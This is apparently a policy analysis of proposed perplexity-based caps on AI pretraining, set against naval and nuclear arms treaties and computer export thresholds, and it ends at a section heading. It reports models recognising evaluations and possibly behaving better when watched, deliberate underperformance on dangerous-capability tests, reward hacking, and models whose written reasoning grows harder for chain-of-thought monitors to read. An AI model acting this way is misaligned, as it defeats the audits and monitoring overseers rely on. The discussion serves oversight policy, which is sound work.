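Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic runs automated audits that score how often a model misbehaves, and of the four models that entered post-training together in its latest generation, Fable 5.2 had the best score. It also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere. A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could do badly on purpose. Inspectors can partly address this by briefly training the model on the task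 and seeing whether its score jumps, but they need access to the model's files to do so.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. Developers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions or recognise that it is being tested. It also has no passing score that every model soon reaches. Ben Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

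A model predicts by giving a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Suppose those probabilities were 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1 over four tokens. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, about 1.27, is the model's loss on the passage. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 3.6, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 3.6 options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

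OpenAI publishes the loss under the name log-perplexity. It measures each model on code from its own codebase that the models did not train on, a choice that Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and METR both note. Taken as natural logarithms, its figures convert like this:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
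| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small drops in loss add up over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability a model gives to a whole 1,000-token file rises by a factor of e^150.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better answer to any particular question. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 0.9 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.19. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because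 perplexity also rewards confidence.

### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki disclosed OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that developers use them to set common limits. Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from models getting better at compressing text, which is mathematically the same as predicting it. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began solving research problems in mathematics that OpenAI staff had thought about for years, though nobody had trained it for those problems. Extrapolating, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

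Under the proposal, developers would jointly work out how to evaluate models in that range by the time anyone first uses them. They would also commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Chain-of-thought monitors are programs that read the intermediate reasoning a model writes down and look for signs of misbehaviour. They work less well as models improve, because a better pretrained model can do more without writing out its reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

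Pachocki named several weaknesses in advance, including that losses are hard to compare across companies, don't correspond to any specific dangerous task, and leave out progress made after pretraining. Another is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable.

In 2026 the frontier began to approach this range much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plotted the 13 models OpenAI had reported and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 about six weeks later. At the old rate, it would not have reached 0.70 until the spring of 2028. A first limit at 0.70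 would therefore start to bind within months if the recent rate continues.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, attributes the bend to catching up. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. Pachocki gives a similar explanation, crediting long-term research and compute for most of the speed-up and automation by AI for only a small part. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter on the proposal, adds that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed it.

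The two kinds of measure have since diverged the other way. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, and that the indices reflect this difference but the loss does not. The hypothesis appeared in a research note that has had less review than METR's usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, the same fall in loss can correspond to different gains in capability in different years, and a limit on loss would need recalibrating for the same reason a compute limit does.

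On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety methods grow. Altman and Brockman think even a well-behaved system would need limits, since "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

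A loss of 0.70 is hard to translate into ability relative to people. The loss measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, and nobody knows which human abilities a model at a given loss will exceed until someone has trained and tested it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A perplexity limit is a reasonable place to stop and examine a model, but developers can't tell from the number what they will find.

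### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and agreed that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool. As the basis for a limit, though, it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic had scored both companies' models on its version of the index:

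| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A ceiling at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher on the capability index. A single ceiling also can't apply to both companies' losses as they stand. In the table, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score within three points of each other on the index, but one company's reported loss is less than a third of the other's.

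Kaplan also argues that developers can easily make pretraining loss worse on purpose. Customers don't choose a product by its pretraining loss, so a developer close to the limit loses nothing by letting it rise. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a method that doesn't predict one token at a time, and none of these need hurt the finished product. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to make the product worse or lie about the result, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

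The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to put small, cheap pretrained models through very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is the more dangerous way to make a model capable. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of the task. Kaplan cites misbehaviour scores for the four models that entered post-training together, where lower is better: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The larger the pretrained model, the better it behaved. The evidence covers only four models from one company, and the best-behaved model was also the one most aware of being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

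The opposing case has merit, and Kaplan concedes part of it. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Stronger pretraining therefore weakens the monitoring that Pachocki's limit is meant to protect. Kaplan replies that the same pretraining also strengthens the models doing the monitoring, and judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater risk. Neither company has published a comparison that would settle the question, such as running the same monitoring tests on two equally capable models, one made mostly by pretraining and the other mostly by reinforcement learning.

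Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: a capability index for finished models, targeted tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still has a person in the loop. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a short cooling-off period before a new model may help with capabilities research. Some of this builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they are also harder to write into a treaty, because someone would have to decide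 what happens when a model is within the limit on loss but over the limit on the capability index.

### Tokenisers, the letter Z and the auditor

Each company has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out within hours of Pachocki's post that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Cutting the same text into more tokens lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 110 on the same 100-word passage. If one company's tokeniser cuts the passage into 130 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.85. If the other's cuts it into 180, the loss per token is 0.61, which is already past Pachocki's window. Under a naive common limit, Anthropic would look much closer to the line.

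Three people at OpenAI, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied quickly that the post was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Ivanov normalised for tokenisers in this way or a similar one. Manheim's complaint was partly about manners, since a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first draft is unfair to them. Tokenisers also change within a company, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for the new one introduced with GPT-4o.

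Deliberate gaming is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a response to Pachocki from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z can be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite. In a subtler version, a model gives a probability of one in a million to some symbol that makes up 1% of the test text. This raises its average loss by about 0.14, which is almost the whole difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that made the breakthroughs in mathematics. A developer could restore the model's use of the symbol in post-training.

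Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch anything so crude. The auditors would read the training code and data, and could train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that may be innocent, such as predicting several tokens at once or using a data mix that happens to make the model worse on the test text. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities a developer cares about. Manheim agreed that sabotage would be trivial but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

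One could imagine companies in one country letting an auditor read their training code, but this is a lot to ask of rival states, because training code and data are the secrets they least want each other to have. A compute limit avoids this problem. A limit on measured capability would also require a test text that neither party had trained on and both trusted. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because the parties could amend the standard when someone found a loophole. They would like it much more if it also limited the overhang of unused methods.

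### Capability at a fixed loss

A limit on compute goes out of date at the rate g, and a limit on loss goes out of date at the rate models improve while their loss stays the same. Ivanov, of the research group Aether, estimated this second rate for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. These were all the open-weight reasoning models with a score on Epoch AI's index and a known pretrained base, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on the available machine. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and then fitted a linear formula that predicts the index score from the loss and the release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.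 With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models rose as a group, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

If that carries over to the frontier, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A margin of 20 index points between the models the cap allows and a dangerous skill would last about 2.9 years, compared with 1.5 years without a cap. Given the interval on Ivanov's rate, the capped figure runs from 2.2 to 4.2 years, which is long enough for the margin to be worth having.

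The result also addresses Toby Ord's criticism that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which developers have lately been training on more heavily. Ivanov's estimate hardly changed whether the test text was code or web pages. But the release date in the formula stands in for every improvement over those eighteen months, including heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer, and whatever open developers copied from stronger closed models. Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers neatly to a world with a cap, where companies could improve models only through post-training and more compute per answer, and would put far more into both. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

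Anthropic's own table gives one check on closed models. Its three Sonnet models of June 2024 to February 2025 had the same loss, 0.279, but their index scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 16.6 a year of Epoch AI's frontier trend. A cap at 0.279 would not have slowed that line of models. Training for reasoning was new then and its gains were unusually large, so this is probably near the worst case for a perplexity limit. Whoever sets such a limit has to guess whether another method with similar gains will appear before the next revision.

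## How naval and nuclear treaties dealt with improving weapons

Between the two world wars, and again from 1969, rival powers agreed on numerical limits for weapons that were still improving, without knowing which improvement would come next. In *Arms Races*, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) based his theory of what such limits do on a distinction between two kinds of arms race. In a quantitative race, each side builds more of the weapons it already has, and the state with more money and determination pulls ahead and stays there. In a qualitative race, each side replaces its weapons with better ones, and the race keeps starting over because each new weapon removes much of the leader's advantage in old ones. Huntington cites a British expert's estimate that when Britain built the *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose main guns were all big ones, it made 75 British warships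 obsolete but only 28 German ones.

Governments control how many weapons they buy much better than they control what scientists discover, so lasting agreements generally limit numbers, and rivals then compete on quality. Huntington welcomed this because a race in numbers takes a growing share of a country's money and young men until the public would rather fight than go on paying, whereas a race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones at similar cost. He thought a ban on intercontinental missiles might be disastrous because an agreement to stop innovating would push rivals back into competing on numbers.

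By Huntington's reasoning, the qualitative limits that most people propose for AI would lead rivals to buy more chips and run more copies of whatever models the agreement allowed. The naval and nuclear treaties are a test of whether competition shifts this way. The relevant facts about each limit are what it measured, how technology got around it, how long it kept constraining the parties, and whether the drafters foresaw the change.

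### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships by tonnage and gun calibre. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The treaty capped new capital ships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and barred the five navies from starting any for ten years, apart from a few listed exceptions. To make tonnages comparable, it defined "standard displacement" as a ship's weight when fully manned and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. It also named every capital ship each navy could keep. Britain kept the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons exceeded the limit for new ships.

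These limits constrained what navies built. The American navy's General Board had first proposed fleets about twice as large, according to a history from Kansas State University. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons that it had ordered in 1921, along with the battleships with 18-inch guns that it was designing. No navy completed a battleship with guns that size until Japan commissioned the *Yamato* in December 1941. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* recounts that the five powers agreed at the London conference of 1930 not to build replacements until the end of 1936. The building holiday therefore lasted about fifteen years.

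Navies improved the ships they had. The Washington Naval Treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old battleship, but barred them from changing the calibre, number or general type of its main guns. They fitted new boilers and better aiming equipment, and American yards modified the guns to elevate higher and so fire farther, a change Britain had argued was a breach.

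The larger change was in aircraft. Each navy could convert two of the hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States finished two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941. The drafters had partly foreseen that weapons would improve. They classed existing carriers as experimental, so that navies could replace them at any age, and they provided for a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". But they limited carriers by tonnage, and a carrier of a given tonnage became far more dangerous as aircraft flew farther and carried heavier bombs.

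### Cruisers at the legal maximum

The Washington treaty capped each smaller warship at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for them. The limits suited Britain, which wanted to keep its Hawkins class. These were the largest cruisers of the day, at just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns. Most cruisers of the First World War had been about half that size and carried 6-inch guns. Within five years, all five signatories were building cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. No admiral wanted to send a 5,000-ton cruiser against one of 10,000 tons, and everyone knew from the treaty how large a rival's ship could be.

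A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) complained that the treaty's "arbitrary characteristics" had produced ships that weren't really cruisers. The writer argued that they were no better than ships with 6-inch guns at raiding commerce, except that they could sail farther, and were worse at protecting the battle line from torpedo attack. Their real use was to destroy other cruisers.

The next conference, at Geneva in 1927, failed largely over these ships. Britain wanted many cruisers and a limit on their size, while the Americans wanted large ones with 8-inch guns. President Hoover's administration then promised a "yardstick", a formula for comparing ships of different size, age and gun calibre, so that a few big cruisers on one side could be counted against many small ones on the other. The two sides never agreed on a formula. *American Foreign Relations* blames the habit of treating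 a political problem as an engineering one.

In 1930 the three largest navies split cruisers into two classes. They agreed to limits of 18 American, 15 British and 12 Japanese ships with 8-inch guns, and set separate tonnage totals for ships with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Designers again built up to the limits. Japan gave the Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns in replaceable turrets, and in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaties, swapped them for ten 8-inch guns. An AI model that gets more post-training after passing inspection raises the same difficulty.

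### The escalator clause

Japan walked out of the second London conference in January 1936, after Britain and the United States refused it an equal navy. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in March does not limit each navy's total tonnage. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits only the size and guns of each ship, and requires each party to send the others a ship's details at least four months before laying its keel.

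The drafters knew that outsiders might ignore these limits, so they included two ways to change them. The first was a default. The limit on battleship guns would drop from 16 inches to 14, but would return to 16 if any of the powers that had signed at Washington failed to agree by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit went back up. The American navy had designed its next battleships to take either gun, and it switched to 16 inches. Britain had already laid down the *King George V* with 14-inch guns and couldn't change without a long delay, so its newest battleships fought the Second World War with the smaller gun.

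The second was Article 25, the escalator clause. If a power outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship over the limits, any party could notify the others that it meant to exceed them too. The parties would then consult, try to keep the departure small, and be free to depart after three months. The 1930 treaty had contained a rougher version for tonnage. In 1936 Britain used it to keep five old cruisers that it was due to scrap, and Japan used it in reply to keep one of its own, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* reports that Japan also prepared to keep extra submarines.

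The parties used Article 25 once, in 1938, and had trouble showing that its condition had been met. According to NavWeaps, an American naval attaché in Tokyo reported in January that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. But Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, conceded in a telegram of 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limits. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) rested the case on Japan's refusal to give any information about its shipbuilding. A few days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he suggested stating that this refusal left the parties no choice but to accept the reports. The treaty powers thus treated Japan's secrecy as grounds for raising the limit.

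The United States gave notice on 31 March. Hull wanted no upper limit on size or guns, and Britain wanted a low one. On 30 June, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the three powers had signed a new limit of 45,000 tons, with guns still limited to 16 inches. He said the new tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest that everyone would accept, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). France's foreign minister, Paul-Boncour, had written that France would keep to the old limits as long as no continental European power departed from them (*The French Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador in France*).

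In three months, the parties had replaced a limit that had stood for sixteen years with a new one. But they had chosen the new number with little knowledge of what Japan was building. According to Navypedia, Japan had settled on nine 460 mm (18.1-inch) guns for the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, by October 1935, five months before the treaty was signed. Japan officially labelled the guns as 40 cm, and NavWeaps notes that their true size stayed secret until after the war. The condition in the French note had also already failed, because Germany had laid down the *Bismarck* in 1936 as a 35,000-ton ship and she came out at over 41,000.

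### Launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on missile defences and the other, lasting five years, on the missiles themselves. The second, the Interim Agreement, counted launchers, meaning silos for land-based missiles and tubes on submarines. Neither side could start new silos after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. A protocol capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

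Both sides chose to limit launchers because they could count them. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, but its images can't show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. The United States had begun deploying missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) in June 1970, which let one missile send each of its warheads to a different target. The silo-launched Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried about ten.

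| | Missile launchers | Warheads that could be aimed separately |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1970 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| United States, June 1979 | 1,710 | about 7,300 |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Soviet Union, June 1979 | 2,348 | about 6,000 |

The American figure for 1979 is calculated from launcher data that the two governments exchanged that year. The United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, 496 Poseidons with ten each, and 664 missiles that could each hit one target. It had added more than 5,000 warheads without adding any launchers. The Soviet figure is rougher because the number of warheads varied between missiles of the same type. Neither figure includes bombs and missiles carried by aircraft.

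The negotiators had foreseen this but failed to stop it. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. Only the Americans had tested MIRVs by then, so each offer favored the side that made it. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

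The limit on launchers affected the two countries unequally. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and had no plans for more, so it gave up nothing it wanted. The Soviet Union had been building silos by the hundred and stopped, but it then put much larger missiles into the silos it had. The agreement barred it from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what counted as "heavy". The SS-19, which replaced the light SS-11 in many silos, was far larger and carried six warheads.

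### SALT II and the 5% rule

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, tried to deal with improving weapons directly. It capped each side's combined total of missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits within that total for missiles with MIRVs. Because neither side could look inside the other's missiles, every missile of a type that had ever been tested with MIRVs counted as having them. The treaty also barred existing types of land-based missile from carrying more warheads than had already been tested on them.

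Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and it had to be a light one. The drafters therefore had to define when a modified missile became a new type. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of fuel from the missiles that either side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. It was also new if its length, greatest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can send towards its targets) differed from theirs by more than 5%.

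This measure left out a missile's accuracy and explosive power. The United States gave 300 of its Minuteman III missiles better guidance and new warheads with about twice the explosive power, but they still counted as the same type. The measure was also hard to check. Each side estimated the other's throw-weights partly from telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test. The treaty forbade encrypting telemetry when that would impede verification, and the two sides argued about how much encryption this allowed.

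The hardest case was the SS-25. The Soviet Union had used the one new type it was allowed on another missile, the SS-24, and maintained that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13 within the 5% margin. The Reagan administration concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight was well over the margin and called the missile a violation. The two sides never settled the dispute, which depended partly on what to count as throw-weight in tests of the SS-13 years earlier.

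SALT II never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, and its limits on MIRVs did constrain them. In 1985 Ronald Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle a Poseidon submarine so that a new Trident submarine could go to sea without exceeding the ceiling. The United States deliberately exceeded the limits in November 1986 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles than they allowed. The two powers first agreed to count and cut strategic warheads in the START treaty of 1991, which included on-site inspections that neither had accepted in 1972.

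### Defences based on other physical principles

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side 100 interceptor launchers at each of two sites, and from 1974 at only one. The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might replace interceptors, so they attached a note to the treaty, Agreed Statement D. It said that if either side created defences "based on other physical principles" that could do the job of interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits on them and agree any amendment.

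Nobody needed Statement D of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for eleven years. In March 1983 Reagan called for a missile defence, plans for which came to rely on space-based weapons, and in October 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. Article V forbids developing, testing or deploying defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. Article II defines a defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty therefore covered only the technology of 1972. On this reading, Statement D allowed the United States to develop and test a space-based laser and required discussion only before deployment.

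Under the older reading, "currently" meant that the list was an example, so Article V covered space weapons of any kind. Statement D applied only to fixed land-based defences, which the treaty allowed countries to develop. Most of the American negotiators supported this reading, and Senator Sam Nunn reached the same conclusion in 1987 after studying the record of the Senate's ratification debate. It also fits the text better, since under Sofaer's reading the ban on space-based defences would have lapsed as soon as somebody invented a better one. The administration said it would follow the older reading in practice, and Congress then withheld money for tests that went beyond it.

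The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's clause on unknown technology held for a time, though much of the enforcement came from the US Congress. The treaty's limit on interceptors lasted thirty years. For much of that time the United States was below the limit, because it had closed its only site in 1976. It gave notice in December 2001 and left the treaty six months later to build defences against smaller missile forces such as North Korea's.

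### Whether limits redirected competition or restrained it

Historians disagree about what the naval limits achieved. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concluded that the system failed to halt rivalry and was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or every technology. Hall also found that it had the unforeseen benefit of letting Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States under the polite name of parity. The U.S. Naval Institute's history is more favourable, reporting that historians now generally agree that the treaties improved relations and cut defence spending, though admirals went on competing in ship design. It attributes the treaties' collapse to political and economic changes, with technology playing little part. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* emphasises Japanese naval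 leaders who wanted an arms race and built the *Yamato* class to break out of the treaties.

Each side's plans before signing help separate restraint from redirection. Britain cancelled ships it had already ordered, which is restraint. The large cruisers are the best example of redirection, because few navies had planned such ships before the treaty made them the obvious thing to build. MIRVs fit neither description well. SALT I didn't cause the move to MIRVs, because the United States first tested the Minuteman III in 1968, before the talks began. But the freeze on launchers made extra warheads per launcher more valuable. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also told Congress that his support for SALT I depended on money for new submarines and bombers.

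Huntington predicted some of this correctly. Limits on numbers did shift competition to quality, and the Soviet Union matched American MIRVs within about five years. But Huntington also expected competition in quality to be safer than competition in numbers, and MIRVs are a strong counterexample. If each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker has to use at least one missile for every silo it destroys. With ten warheads per missile, it can threaten all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles by aiming two warheads at each, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

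### Ships, missiles and models

The naval and nuclear limits lasted as long as they did partly because the weapons were slow to build. The battleship *North Carolina* took three and a half years from keel to commissioning, and the *Iowa*, the first ship to use the 45,000-ton limit of June 1938, joined the fleet in February 1943. Three months of consultation under the escalator clause added little delay to such a timetable. AI models change faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in September. In three months, the compute needed for a given skill falls by about a quarter if methods improve threefold a year, and by more than 40% if they improve tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI. The 1936 treaty required four months' notice before laying a keel, which is longer than many training runs.

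Fast production also undermines Huntington's reason for expecting parity. He argued that no lead is decisive when a weapon takes several years to get from design to large numbers, because word leaks out and the rival starts its own programme in time. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model within days of finishing its training, on chips it already has. Rivals do catch up quickly in AI, but published models still trail the best closed ones by four months, which may be long enough to use the lead.

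The older weapons were not easy to measure either. Attachés could count the battleships in a Japanese yard but were wrong about their guns, and satellites could count silos but not warheads. In both cases the parties limited what they could see, but the most important improvement was hidden. AI presents the same problem, because data centres are visible but the methods used inside them are not.

The larger difference between warships and AI models is that models can be copied. The Washington treaty required a navy to disable a surplus ship within six months and finish scrapping it within eighteen, by sinking it, breaking it up or converting it into a target. Rivals could confirm that the ship was gone, and replacing it took years. If a government agreed to give up a model above a ceiling, it could delete the model in front of inspectors, but they would have no way to know whether anyone had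 kept a copy.

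## Performance thresholds for exported computers and chips

Since the 1980s the United States and its allies have required their companies to get a licence before selling computers above a set performance level to certain countries. Exceeding the threshold triggers the licence requirement, but officials may still approve the sale. If they routinely refuse a buyer, the threshold works as a ceiling that the buyer never agreed to. Export thresholds are also the longest record of governments setting a numerical threshold for computing performance and revising it as performance grew.

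### The supercomputer line

The American controls measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the figure from a machine's design, without running the machine. It was an upper limit on speed, and real programs fell short of it by varying amounts.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the threshold from 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any machine above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while buyers in Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, which had separate thresholds for civilian and military buyers until 2000. The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in that tier.

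| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers 2,000) | 4.7× |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers 6,500) | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, an average of one doubling a year, but the increases were uneven. The 1996 threshold lasted three and a half years, and then two presidents raised it five times in thirty months.

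The allies did not always set the same thresholds. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. In 1993 the United States raised the threshold in that agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent, and Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. Until 1994 a committee of Western allies, CoCom, could also block a member's exports to the Eastern bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keeps a common list of controlled goods but lets each member decide its own licences.

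The administration based the January 2002 threshold on servers that would use Intel's forthcoming Itanium processor. Each processor was rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular kind of server with 32 of them was rated at about 190,000. The administration expected these servers to be on sale around the world within months, so it raised the threshold to allow their export. In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, objected that the official justification focused on the machines' availability, and it called for a more thorough analysis.

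### The wait that Congress imposed

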